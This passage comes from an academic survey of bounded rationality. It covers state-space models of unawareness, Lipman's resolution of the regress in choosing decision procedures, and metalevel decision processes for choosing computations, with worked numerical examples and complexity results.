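The lattice also represents what agents think about each other's awareness. Suppose the owner has thought only of the lawsuit and the buyer only of the innovation. The owner thinks the firm is worth 90 or 100, and the buyer thinks it is worth 100 or 110. At a price of 100, both want to trade. Each also expects the other to be willing, because each believes the other has thought of neither event and values the firm at exactly 100.

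In the standard model, this cannot happen if knowledge is always true. If it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade at 100, then in all the relevant states the value has to be at least 100 for the buyer and at most 100 for the owner. The value is therefore exactly 100, and neither can expect to gain.

The separate spaces are essential. Heifetz and colleagues note that the 1998 theorem applies again if one pools all the states into a single ordinary space and keeps each agent's possibility sets.

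### Conditions for real states only

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem does not show that standard state-space models preclude unawareness. The proof assumes that the three conditions hold in every state. But a model includes some states only to specify what an agent cannot rule out. For example, an economist studying rational people who doubt each other's rationality has to include states in which they are irrational, without predicting that anyone will be. Dekel and colleagues suggest allowing "subjective" states in which a statement is neither true nor false. Fritz and Lederman instead keep classical logic in every state and let the conditions on unawareness fail in the subjective ones.

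They also argue directly that KU introspection must fail somewhere. By the first two steps of the proof, an agent unaware of $E$ doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of $E$. Models usually represent an agent's not knowing something by including a state that the agent considers possible and in which that thing is false. Here, that must be a state in which the agent does know that it is unaware of $E$.

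One of their models has four states. In state 1 the agent can't rule out any of them, and in each of the others it knows which state it is in. Awareness depends on how the agent groups the states, and it is aware of an event only if the event doesn't split a group:

| State | The agent's groups | Aware of the event {2}? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} | No |
| 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} | Yes |
| 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} | No |
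| 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} | No |

In states 3 and 4 the agent knows that it is unaware of {2}, which violates KU introspection. In state 1 it doesn't know this, and all three conditions hold there. If state 1 is the only real state, the model describes an agent with genuine unawareness in a single ordinary state space. In state 1 the agent also knows that it is unaware of something, though it can't name any such event. Hart could similarly have set money aside for rules he hadn't thought of.

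The example refutes the general claim that standard state spaces exclude unawareness. However, the modeller must specify which states are real and include others that describe an agent nobody expects to encounter.

Fritz and Lederman then prove an impossibility result of their own that holds even in a single state. Suppose that an agent aware of "not E" is always aware of E, and that an agent aware of "E and F" is always aware of each part. Any event E is the same set of states as "E and $\Omega$", so an agent aware of E is aware of $\Omega$, and hence of its negation, the empty event. The empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F" for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event.

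They respond by rejecting the assumption about "and" for two kinds of awareness: attending to an event and having the concepts needed to think of it. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" describes the same impossible event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole". Someone who has the concept of a sheep but not of a black hole can still think of this event. They conclude that standard state spaces may be adequate for these two kinds of awareness.

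### Giving up necessitation or plausibility

In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) attributes the problem to necessitation. He argues that unaware agents violate it because agents who always know what they don't know satisfy it, and unaware agents don't always know what they don't know. The conclusion doesn't follow, because necessitation can hold for other reasons. Watson doesn't always know what he doesn't know, but he satisfies necessitation because he knows $\Omega$ in every state. Rathke himself notes in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) that necessitation follows directly from the standard definition of $K$.

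In 2023 he proposed a new knowledge operator, $K'(E) = K(E) \setminus U(E)$, which removes from $K(E)$ any state in which the agent is unaware of $E$. He treats an agent that is unaware of some event as also unaware of $\Omega$, so the agent no longer knows $\Omega$ and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. But $\Omega$ was the only event Watson knew on the quiet night, state c, so under the new operator he knows nothing there. Recalculating his unawareness with that operator makes him unaware of every event in that state, which is the trivial unawareness that Dekel and colleagues had already allowed.

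The operator can meet all three of the 1998 conditions if we add a state d, in which nobody comes but there is a fire, which Watson would smell. On the quiet night he then knows "a, b or c" and is still unaware of a human intruder. But he doesn't know "a, b, c or d", although it follows from what he knows. The three-state example of Dekel and colleagues had the same fault, and weak necessitation excludes both examples.

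The 2024 version gives the agent no possible states when it is unaware, and counts it as knowing an event only if its set of possible states isn't empty. Such an agent again knows nothing and is unaware of everything. In states like Watson's, where the set isn't empty, a more limited unawareness is still possible, but Rathke acknowledges that AU introspection fails there. The 2024 operator is monotone, so by the theorem, an agent that meets all three conditions still knows nothing in any state where it is unaware of something.

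Holliday's objection to plausibility is more persuasive. By KU introspection, "the agent doesn't know that it is unaware of E" is true in every state, so this event is $\Omega$. An agent can know $\Omega$ by knowing that it is raining or not raining. Plausibility then implies that this agent is aware of its own unawareness of E, merely because an analyst could describe $\Omega$ in those terms. Holliday compares this to claiming that a student who is aware of a number must be aware of every other number from which one could calculate it.

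He therefore applies the second half of plausibility only when $\neg K(E)$ is not all of $\Omega$. This restriction blocks the second step of the proof. He then constructs models with real unawareness that satisfy all the remaining conditions.

Holliday also criticises the converse of plausibility, which Heifetz and colleagues build into their definition of unawareness. An investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable doesn't know that it is profitable, and doesn't know that he doesn't know. The definition therefore makes him unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it. He may instead be unaware of the type of fraud that the firm is using to hide its losses.

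### Being aware of a question and knowing its answer

None of these models limits what an agent can work out about the things it is aware of. Knowledge in the lattice is still monotone, so an agent knows every consequence of what it knows that its vocabulary can express. Holliday likewise describes his agents as "logically perfect within the domain of their awareness".

The box illustrates this. Suppose an agent has never thought about the digits of √2. In the lattice, the states it considers possible lie in a space that leaves out those digits. When someone shows it the blackboard, it moves to a richer space. If the states there have to be mathematically consistent, the agent knows the 10,000th digit as soon as it thinks of the question, as in Savage's theory. Impossible worlds, by contrast, can represent doubt about the digit, but only for an agent whose list of worlds already includes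 the question.

Limited computation can cause unawareness. Heifetz and colleagues suggest that people who run out of computing resources may describe the world differently, each unaware of the descriptions that others use. For example, a chess player with a minute left may never think of a quiet rook move. But in their lattice model, each agent's vocabulary is part of the state. Thinking of a new possibility uses no computation, and nothing in the model determines which possibilities the player would find in a minute of search.

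Fritz and Lederman discuss a kind of awareness they call processing, which does involve limits on computation. The idea comes from the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, who suggested in 1988 that an agent might count as aware of a formula if it can compute whether the formula is true within a certain amount of time or memory. This kind of awareness applies to sentences, not events. In a standard state space, a short tautology and a very long one are the same event, though a person can check the first at once and may never finish checking the second. Fritz and Lederman do not claim that standard spaces can represent this difference.

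## Deciding how to decide: the regress of ever larger choice problems

Many models of bounded rationality assume that thinking uses up time or other resources, and that the agent makes the best trade-off between these resources and the quality of its choice. But if the best action is too hard for an agent to find, it is odd to assume that the agent can find the best procedure for choosing an action. A modeller could add the problem of choosing a procedure for choosing procedures, but the same objection applies to that problem and to every further problem added in this way.

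In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the same problem with the cost of solving P included. Solving F(P) also has a cost, which is included only in F(F(P)), and so on without end.

### Earlier statements of the regress

Savage wrote in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to be decided on would probably lead to "fruitless and endless regression". According to Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), the economist Sidney Winter was the first to raise the problem in a discussion of bounded rationality, in 1975. Winter suspected that an optimisation that took its own costs into account would run into the logical difficulties of self-reference.

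The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument in 1949 against the view that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. That planning would need earlier planning, and so on, which Ryle thought was enough to refute the view. Mongin replies that an infinite regress is not always a fault. Game theorists often assume that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever, but they can restate this assumption without an infinite list. For decisions, he asks whether the answer stays the same from some level onwards.

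He gives an example in which it doesn't, adapted from a 1988 paper he wrote with Bernard Walliser. A firm wants a rule for how many workers to hire at each wage. Programmers calculate the rule and earn the same wage as the other workers. Rules with more distinct numbers cost more to calculate.

Suppose a firm's best number of workers is 100 when the wage is low and 50 when it is high. A rule containing both numbers costs more in programmers' pay than one that always gives 100. Counting that cost, the firm does better to use "always 100" when the wage is low and "always 50" when it is high. But choosing between these two rules according to the wage is itself a rule with two results, so it costs more than always choosing the same one. The firm then has a reason to replace this rule too, and the same happens at every later level.

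Mongin argues that optimising can sometimes be irrational, but does not present this as an impossibility theorem. The example is weaker than it looks, because if "always 100" and "always 50" cost the same, the firm still hires 100 or 50 workers at every level. The regress never produces a final method of calculation, but it doesn't change the hiring decision.

Conlisk recommends that economists stop at F(P). In his version, the agent chooses how much effort $T$ to spend on a decision, at a cost of $C$ per unit. More effort tends to move the decision from a free rule of thumb towards the perfect choice. The agent picks the $T$ that maximizes its expected payoff minus $CT$. If effort is free, the agent behaves like the economic man of traditional theory, and if effort is very expensive, it uses the rule of thumb.

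He admits that this doesn't escape the objection, because F(P) is often harder to solve than P. An agent might learn the right amount of effort by trial and error, but only if it faces a long series of problems that all call for the same amount. Otherwise, he says, the assumption may be only a convenient compromise.

### A payment that depends on a prime number

Lipman approached the regress differently in 1991, asking whether a modeller could describe a single problem that contains all of the agent's options, including every way of thinking about them.

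His example resembles the box problem. Action 0 pays \$100 and action 1 pays $f(1)$ dollars, but here $f(1)$ is 0 if the 500-digit number in front of the agent is prime and 200 otherwise.

The first problem, $P_0 = (D_0, u_0, S_0)$, has three parts:

- $D_0$ is the set of actions, here 0 and 1.
- $S_0$ is the set of states as the agent perceives them, here "prime" and "composite". One of the two is an impossible world.
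- $u_0(d,s)$ is the utility that the agent perceives in option $d$ if the state is $s$.

Suppose the agent values each dollar equally and thinks there is a 60% chance that the number is prime. Action 1 is then worth 0.4 × 200 = \$80, so without further thought the agent takes the \$100.

The agent could also test the number for primality first. Lipman represents a computation as a function $c: S \to L$, which assigns each state a word from a language $L$. The language might contain all strings of 0s and 1s, or just "yes" and "no". The primality test gives "yes" in the prime state and "no" in the composite one, so the agent learns the state by reading the result.

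A decision procedure is a tree of such computations. It starts with either a computation or an action, and an action ends the procedure. Each computation has one branch for each word that might result, and each branch continues with another computation or an action. Taking an action immediately also counts as a procedure, so the new set of options includes all the old ones. Lipman does not require a procedure to stop.

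One procedure is to test the number, take the \$100 if it is prime, and choose action 1 if it is composite. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = \$140, before subtracting the cost of the test.

### From one set of options to the next

The agent may not know what the test will cost. Suppose it costs \$10 on a fast calculator and \$90 on a slow one, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to have either. The modeller then needs a second set of states, $S_1$, containing "fast" and "slow". The agent can also find out which calculator it has, for example by reading the manual for \$5, so the modeller has to add procedures that include reading the manual.

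| Problem | New procedure | Its perceived value | Best option overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_0$ | None | – | Take the \$100 |
| $P_1$ | Test the number, then act | 140 − 50 = \$90 | Take the \$100 |
| $P_2$ | Read the manual, then test only if the calculator is fast | ½ × 130 + ½ × 100 − 5 = \$110 | Read the manual |

A modeller who stopped at $P_1$, as Conlisk suggests, would wrongly predict that the agent takes the \$100 at once.

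In general, let $\bar S_n$ combine all the sets of states from $S_0$ to $S_n$, and let $\mathcal{D}(\bar S_n)$ be the set of all procedures that the agent can build from computations on those states. Each set of options leads to the next:

$$D_{n+1} = \mathcal{D}(\bar S_n)$$

The modeller then adds the agent's uncertainty about the new procedures and repeats the step. Lipman requires only that an enlargement leave the agent's view of its earlier options unchanged. For example, action 1 is still worth \$80 after the modeller adds the manual to the model.

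A fixed point is a set of options that this operation leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the states cover all the agent's uncertainty about its options, and the options include every way of resolving that uncertainty. The example reaches a fixed point at $P_2$ if the agent knows exactly what resources every procedure in $P_2$ would use in each combination of states, because no uncertainty is then left to resolve.

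Even at a fixed point, the agent can't resolve everything. Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

### Why finite levels may not be enough

An agent may be unsure how long it will take to find the right page of the manual, and whether checking the index would help. If new options always bring some new uncertainty, as Lipman assumes, the set of options keeps growing and no finite level is a fixed point.

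The modeller could pool the options and the states from all the finite levels. The pooled states cover all the uncertainty about the pooled options, but they usually make new procedures possible. In one such procedure, the agent first finds out whether the number is prime, then how long the test would take, then how long it would take to find that out, and so on through every level. This procedure uses states from all the levels, so it doesn't belong to any one of them and is missing from the pooled options. But it should be one of the agent's options, because the pooled states contain everything the agent would find out.

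This procedure never stops, but some procedures that stop quickly cause the same problem. Suppose a computation can return any whole number. A procedure could run it, use a second computation to answer a question from level $n$ if the result is $n$, and then act. It runs only two computations, but its branches include questions from infinitely many levels.

Even if we treat the endless procedure as the limit of procedures that follow it for $n$ steps and then act, the agent's view of these shorter procedures need not determine its view of the endless one. The agent might think each shorter procedure sensible and still consider it a disaster never to act.

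### Continuing past infinity

A transfinite sequence continues after infinitely many steps, and ordinal numbers label its positions. The position $\omega$ comes after all the finite positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is followed by $\omega + 1$, $\omega + 2$ and so on, and $\omega + \omega$ comes after all of those. Lipman extends his construction along these positions. He pools everything constructed so far at $\omega$ and at any later position with no immediate predecessor. At every other position, he adds the procedures that the previous states allow.

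The sequence eventually reaches a fixed point because a single procedure can draw on only a limited number of levels. Suppose the language is countable, meaning that one could number its words 1, 2, 3 and so on. A history, which is a path through a procedure's tree up to a given point, is a finite list of words. There are therefore only countably many histories, and the procedure uses at most countably many computations. Lipman also limits how many levels a single computation can draw on. If this limit is also countable, the whole procedure draws on countably many levels.

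Now let the sequence run to $\omega_1$, the first position with uncountably many positions before it. For any countable collection of positions before $\omega_1$, there is another position that comes after all of them and still before $\omega_1$. Each procedure that one can build from the states pooled at $\omega_1$ was therefore already available at some earlier position. Pooling adds nothing new, so

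$$D_{\omega_1} = \mathcal{D}(\bar S_{\omega_1}).$$

Lipman's general theorem uses the cofinality of a position, which is the length of the shortest sequence of earlier positions that eventually reaches or passes every earlier position. A position where the modeller pools is a fixed point exactly when its cofinality exceeds both the number of histories in any procedure and the limit on levels per computation. For any language and any such limit, some position meets this condition.

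Without the limit on levels, each pooling would allow a new computation that draws on all the earlier levels at once, and the options would never stop growing.

Agents with limited time and memory usually don't need such a long sequence. If each procedure must stop within some finite number of steps, and each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, then a procedure can involve only finitely many levels, so the pool at $\omega$ is already a fixed point. Lipman accepts that such limits suit an agent that must decide within a fixed time, but he thinks that in many problems there is always time for one more computation.

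### The modeller's sequence and the agent's choice

The modeller uses this sequence of levels to find a complete description of the agent's problem. The agent then makes one choice from the final set of options, without going through the levels itself. In bounded optimality, too, someone other than the agent can compare the possible programs.

Mongin warns that moving the regress from the agent to the theorist doesn't automatically remove it. Some economists say that agents optimise only up to a certain level. He argues that such agents either aren't really optimising or are unknowingly optimising at the higher levels. In the second case, the economist still has to define the costs at those levels. Lipman's theorem partly addresses this worry by guaranteeing that the theorist's sequence of option sets ends. It doesn't guarantee that the best choice stays the same from one level to the next,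 a kind of convergence that fails in Mongin's firm.

The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent should stop thinking. Lin (2014) asks what would make it rational to stop the regress at some finite point, as people do every day. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes two strategies that philosophers have tried, weakening the norms of rationality and judging behaviour by the deliberation that produced it. He defends a third, which he calls level separation.

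Lipman does establish that the optimality assumption is consistent. A modeller can suppose without contradiction that an agent with limited powers of reasoning chooses the procedure that looks best to it. This partly answers Savage's worry about paradox.

### Could anyone write the final problem down?

Lipman says that his result is nonconstructive. He proves that a suitable set of options, states and utilities exists but gives no method for finding one.

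If every level adds at least two new states, the pool at $\omega$ already contains uncountably many combinations, so nobody could list them. A modeller might still describe the set briefly, just as one can describe all infinite sequences of "yes" and "no" without listing any. Specifying how good each procedure looks to the agent in each state is harder. The definition of $f$ does not determine whether the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the number is prime, or whether it expects the test to cost \$10 or \$90. Lipman takes such perceptions as given.

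There may be no best option. Lipman's theorem places almost no restrictions on the utilities, so in an infinite set of procedures each one could look slightly better than the last. Conlisk also doubts that the limit of such a regress, if there is one, would describe any real decision maker.

### Choosing what looks best

Lipman completes the model by assuming that the agent chooses the option it perceives to be best. He argues that if an agent doesn't choose the best option in the modeller's description, it must see the problem differently. In his view, the modeller should then correct the description of what the agent perceives instead of inventing a "boundedly rational" way of choosing. These perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate", but Lipman sees no other way to explain behaviour, since nobody can hope to predict pure whim. He cites the philosopher Karl Popper,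 who observed that we try to understand even the actions of lunatics by asking what they thought they were doing.

The assumption that an agent chooses what it considers best rules out very little by itself. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, points out that it can explain any single choice. The standard theory makes predictions because it also assumes that preferences stay the same when the options change. For example, a diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should still pick fish when the pasta runs out.

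Lipman's requirement that new options leave the agent's view of the old ones unchanged sounds similar, but it applies to a modeller describing one situation more fully. It doesn't connect the agent's choices in different situations, and Lipman expects such connections to fail. In a game with 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice that the first strategy is worse than the second if they are next to each other in a table. If the second is moved to row 20,000, the player may miss this and use the first. Although the two tables describe the same game, the modeller would have to give the player different perceptions in each.

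Whether the assumption is true by definition depends on how the modeller identifies what the agent perceives as best. If the only evidence is the choice itself, no behaviour could contradict the assumption. If there is other evidence, such as what the agent says or how it chooses in simpler problems, the assumption can be false. A smoker may sincerely think it best not to light another cigarette and light one anyway. Mongin makes a related point about standard economics. He argues that the existence of an agent's utility function does not imply that the agent will choose the option that maximises it, although theorists tend to take this for granted.

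The model makes testable predictions once we add assumptions about the agent's perceptions. Suppose the agent with the calculator reads the manual and finds that the calculator is slow. With the original payments, it takes the \$100. If action 1 paid \$300 for a composite number instead of \$200, it would be worth 0.4 × 300 = \$120, and the agent should choose it without testing the number. This prediction depends on the agent still thinking there is a 60% chance that the number is prime. Lipman says a complete theory would derive such perceptions from the objective facts of the problem and then derive the choice from the perceptions. His model covers only the second step.

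## Choosing the next calculation: deliberation as a sequence of states

Lipman takes as given how good each way of thinking looks to the agent. Computer scientists usually calculate this. They give the agent an estimated value for each option and a probability for each result a computation might produce. They can then work out how much the computation is likely to improve the agent's choice and compare this with the time and other resources it would use.

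J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good both proposed choosing computations in this way in 1968. Matheson took the idea from the theory of the value of information, which covers questions such as how much an oil company should pay for a geological survey. Good wanted to direct the search of a chess program. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in related work on a program for the board game Othello. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) formulates the problem as a Markov decision process whose states are stages of the agent's deliberation.

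### States, moves and costs

A metalevel decision process models how an agent chooses what to compute next, rather than what to do in the world. Its state $s$ records the results of the computations so far, often as a summary such as the current estimate of each option's value. In each state, the agent either performs another computation or stops and takes the option with the highest estimate. Each computation reduces the agent's reward by $c$ and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the earlier results.

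Let $\mu_i(s)$ be the expected utility of option $i$ given the results in $s$. If the agent stops after $N$ computations in state $S_N$, its expected total is

$$E\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right].$$

An optimal policy makes this as large as possible. Its value satisfies a Bellman equation like the farmer's, without discounting:

$$V^*(s) = \max\left\{\max_i \mu_i(s),\; \max_e \left(-c + E[V^*(s') \mid s, e]\right)\right\}$$

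The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of performing the best computation $e$ and continuing optimally from the resulting state $s'$.

The value of computation is the expected gain from a computation if the agent acts immediately afterwards, minus the cost:

$$\text{VOC}(e,s) = E\left[\max_i \mu_i(s')\right] - \max_i \mu_i(s) - c$$

An agent choosing between \$100 and the box that depends on √2 would get \$180 on average by taking the box without calculating. If it calculates the digit first, it takes the \$200 box nine times in ten and the \$100 otherwise, which averages 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = \$190. So the calculation is worth \$10 minus its cost. The calculation is worth nothing to the traveller who needs exactly \$100 for the train, because she can already get home by taking the money.

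*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of computation differently, including the net benefit of any further computations the agent would go on to perform. The two definitions agree for the box, where there is only one calculation, but they can differ when there are several.

### A sure half or an unknown chance

Hay and colleagues study an agent that can simulate its options before choosing. Suppose one option always pays ½. The other pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent thinks every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each simulation of the uncertain option succeeds with that same unknown probability.

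After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the estimate of the uncertain option is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The uncertain option is worth ½ before any simulations, ⅔ after one success and ⅓ after one failure. The first simulation is equally likely to succeed or fail. If it succeeds, the agent takes the uncertain option, worth ⅔, and if it fails, the agent takes the sure ½. The average is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ = 7/12, so the simulation raises the expected payoff by 1/12 and is worth running if the computation it uses lowers the payoff by less than that.

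Suppose it succeeds. A second simulation would raise the estimate to ¾ or lower it to ½. In neither case would the agent have a reason to switch to the sure option, so this simulation on its own is worth nothing. But two more simulations could both fail, which would lower the estimate to ⅖ and make the agent switch. The possible results are:

| Next two simulations | Probability | New estimate | The agent gets |
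|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 1/2 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| One of each | 1/3 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Two failures | 1/6 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

The average of the last column is 41/60. Without the simulations the agent would get ⅔, or 40/60, so the pair is worth 1/60.

The agent can do better by running the second calculation only if the first fails, instead of committing to both in advance, because after a success the second can't change its choice. The first fails with probability ⅓, so the expected cost is $4c/3$, and the plan is worthwhile whenever $c$ is below 1/80.

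A one-step rule, which Hay and colleagues call myopic, performs a computation only if that computation would be worth its cost on its own. With a cost of 0.01 per simulation, this rule stops after the first simulation. The optimal policy continues:

| Successes, failures | Estimate | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | Simulate |
| 1, 0 | 2/3 | Simulate |
| 2, 0 | 3/4 | Take the uncertain option |
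| 1, 1 | 1/2 | Simulate |
| 2, 1 | 3/5 | Simulate |
| 3, 1 | 2/3 | Take the uncertain option |
| 2, 2 | 1/2 | Simulate |
| 3, 2 | 4/7 | Take the uncertain option |

The moves are the same with successes and failures swapped, except that the agent ends by taking the sure ½. It stops simulating when either successes or failures lead by two, or after five simulations.

The estimate is ⅔ both after one success and after three successes and a failure, but the best next step differs because another result would change the estimate less after four simulations than after one. A state therefore has to record how firm an estimate is as well as its value. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) uses the whole transcript of computations and results as the state, so that the model also covers searches for which no shorter summary is enough.

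In this case, stopping early lowers the expected total only slightly, from 0.577 under the optimal policy to 0.573 under the one-step rule. Both totals include the deduction for running simulations.

An agent that follows the optimal policy has what Good called type II rationality, but this doesn't guarantee a good result. If the true success rate is 0.6, the first two simulations both fail with probability 0.16, and the agent then takes the sure ½ although the other option is better. It has still acted as type II rationality requires, because another simulation was not worth the 0.01 penalty given what it knew. Without that penalty, another simulation would always be worth running, and the agent would never have a reason to act.

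### How long the best policy continues

Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. In the example, an agent that knew the exact success rate would get an average of ¾ when the rate is above ½ and take the sure ½ otherwise. Its overall average would be ⅝, which is ⅛ more than it would get by choosing immediately, so the value of perfect information is ⅛. At a cost of 0.01 per simulation, the optimal policy therefore runs at most 12.5 simulations on average, and the policy in the table averages 2.8.

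There may be no limit on the number of simulations an agent runs in a single case. Suppose the agent knows that the uncertain option's success rate is either ⅓ or ⅔, and at first considers both equally likely. Its belief about the rate then depends only on how many more successes than failures it has seen. If the two counts are equal, its belief is the same as it was at the start.

When each simulation costs 0.006, the best policy is to continue until one result leads by two. A tie leads to another tie two simulations later with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give ⅓), so a run of ties can be any length. If the results are still tied after 200 simulations, the agent has spent 1.2, which is more than the reward for a certain success. It still continues, because it can't recover what it has spent and another simulation is worth as much as the first was. A rational agent can therefore spend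 more on a decision than the decision is worth. The chance of a run of ties this long is tiny, and the probability that the agent never stops is zero.

For the earlier example, with every success rate equally likely, there is a firm limit. Hay and colleagues derive it from two theorems about the one-step rule:

- If the one-step rule performs a computation in some state, the optimal policy doesn't stop there either.
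- If the one-step rule stops in a state and in every state that further computation could lead to, the optimal policy stops there too.

Let the sure option pay $\lambda$. After $n$ simulations, one more can gain at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$ before its cost. Once this has fallen to $c$, the one-step rule stops, and it would also stop in every later state because $n$ can only grow. The optimal policy therefore runs at most

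$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{c} - 3$$

simulations. With $\lambda = ½$ and $c = 0.01$ this is 22, well above the five that the agent actually needs. The limit does, however, mean that a computer can find the best policy by working backwards from the states in which the agent is sure to stop. The time this takes grows only with the square of $1/c$.

### Why each calculation cannot have its own score

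With several uncertain options, the agent must also decide which one to examine. Hay and colleagues show that, for metalevel decisions in general, the agent cannot get the best policy by scoring each option only on its own results and always examining the one with the highest score. In many bandit problems, a score of this kind, the Gittins index, does give the best policy.

Their example has two uncertain options. Option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. The agent can find out either value exactly for 0.2. There is also a third option with a known value. The table gives the expected total for each first move if the agent continues as well as possible:

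| Known option | Stop now | Examine A first | Examine B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Worth 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

If the known option is worth 0, the agent should start with A, but if it is worth 1, the agent should start with B. Discovering that B is bad is more useful when the agent has a good alternative. Since A and B are the same in both rows, scores based on them alone would give the same order in both.

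Around 2010, leading Go programs used a rule called UCT, which comes from bandit theory, to choose which moves to simulate. A gambler loses money by trying a bad slot machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues argue that bandit rules therefore examine unpromising moves too little. These rules also don't specify when to stop simulating and play.

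They tested an alternative called the blinkered policy. For each option, it works out the best plan for simulating that option alone, for as many steps as needed, and then takes the first step of the most valuable plan. In a test with 25 uncertain options and 1,000 trials, it did clearly better than the one-step rule and the bandit rules over a wide range of penalties per simulation. The one-step rule soon reached states in which no single simulation could change its choice, and it stopped there however small the penalty was.

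For Go, where the agent has no prior probabilities for how good its moves are, they used a cruder estimate of the value of more simulations. They applied it only to the choice of the program's next move and used UCT for the rest of the search. On a 9 × 9 board, their version of the program Pachi won up to 64% of games against the UCT version when each had 10,000 simulations per move. Part of this gain came from stopping early in easy positions and saving the unused simulations for later positions.

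### The difficulty of finding the best policy

The number of metalevel states grows very quickly with the number of options. With one uncertain option and up to 100 simulations, there are 5,151 possible combinations of successes and failures. With ten such options sharing the same 100 simulations, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$. A computer can't solve the Bellman equation by listing that many states, and *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives strong reasons to doubt that any shortcut works in every case.

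In one of their problems, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and must send out delivery trucks in three cities at 5 a.m. A computer can improve the routes in each city, and the company knows exactly how much it would save for each hour of computing. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With a sixth hour, it could save 4 by spending all six on the third city. The best use of the first hour therefore depends on how many hours there are in total.

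Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means that one can check a proposed schedule quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds a good one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty disappears if each additional hour spent on a city always saves less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm note, however, that algorithms often need a set-up period before they produce any improvement, so a later hour can save more than an earlier one.

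In another problem, a robot can dig at one of three sites. Before digging, it can test the sites for gold, silver or copper, but it has only five units of time for testing. The best plan is to test for silver, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. Choosing which test to run first is NP-hard, even if each site allows only one test and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1.

They consider their third result the most significant. It concerns a robot that has reached a gap in the floor and must choose questions that will reveal whether the gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. In general this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Computer scientists believe that some of those problems are harder than the NP-complete ones.

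These results apply to agents with a fixed limit on computation. Conitzer and Sandholm left open the case where each computation instead reduces the agent's payoff. Economists had already studied a similar problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps one prize. If the searcher must open a box before taking its prize, a simple score for each box gives the best policy. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the searcher may also take a box unopened. The choice between A and B above is a small case of this problem, in which opening a box corresponds to running a computation.

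Fu and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method that gets arbitrarily close to the best expected payoff, though reducing the error may greatly increase the running time. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi, 2022) shows that some optimal policy uses only two fixed orders of inspection and switches between them at most once. Finding an optimal policy can therefore be hard even when a simple, nearly optimal one exists. Conitzer and Sandholm say that their results are not an argument against metareasoning, since many individual cases may be easy.

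### Thinking about what to think is free

The simulation example subtracts 0.01 for each simulation the agent runs but nothing for working out whether to run it. With ten options, working that out could take far more computation than the simulations. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects that, by the theory's own reasoning, the search for a good metalevel policy should be penalized too.

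Accounting for the work of choosing computations brings back the regress from the previous section. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) studies a class of planning problems for which the best metalevel policy can be found in polynomial time. Even for these problems, metareasoning adds too much work to ignore, so the agent has to divide its time between planning and deciding how to plan. The metalevel decision process avoids the regress by penalizing computations at only one level, as Conlisk's F(P) does.

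This is a reasonable approximation when choosing a computation takes much less effort than performing it. An engineer whose simulations each run overnight can spend a few seconds deciding which one to run next. The policy can also be calculated in advance and reused. The table of best moves above took some work to calculate, but an agent that faces the same kind of choice every day only has to look up its state. Even if the best policy takes too much computation to find in practice, solving small cases shows how much worse a simpler rule performs and why, as it did for the one-step rule.

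Training can also produce a policy in advance, and several research groups have tried this with language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) reward a piece of reasoning for how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. They generated four pieces of reasoning for each question, trained the model on those with above-average rewards, and repeated this five times. Averaged over four sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 50.1% accuracy with 171 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, compared with 47.4% and 223 tokens when it was trained only on reasoning that led to correct answers. The model trained with the reward also wrote about half as much on questions it could answer without reasoning as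 on the others. The reward applies to a whole piece of reasoning after the model has finished it, so the model doesn't calculate the value of each next step. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) is closer to a metalevel decision process. It uses a separate controller that decides at successive points whether the model should continue or answer, given a penalty per token.

### People who pay to look ahead

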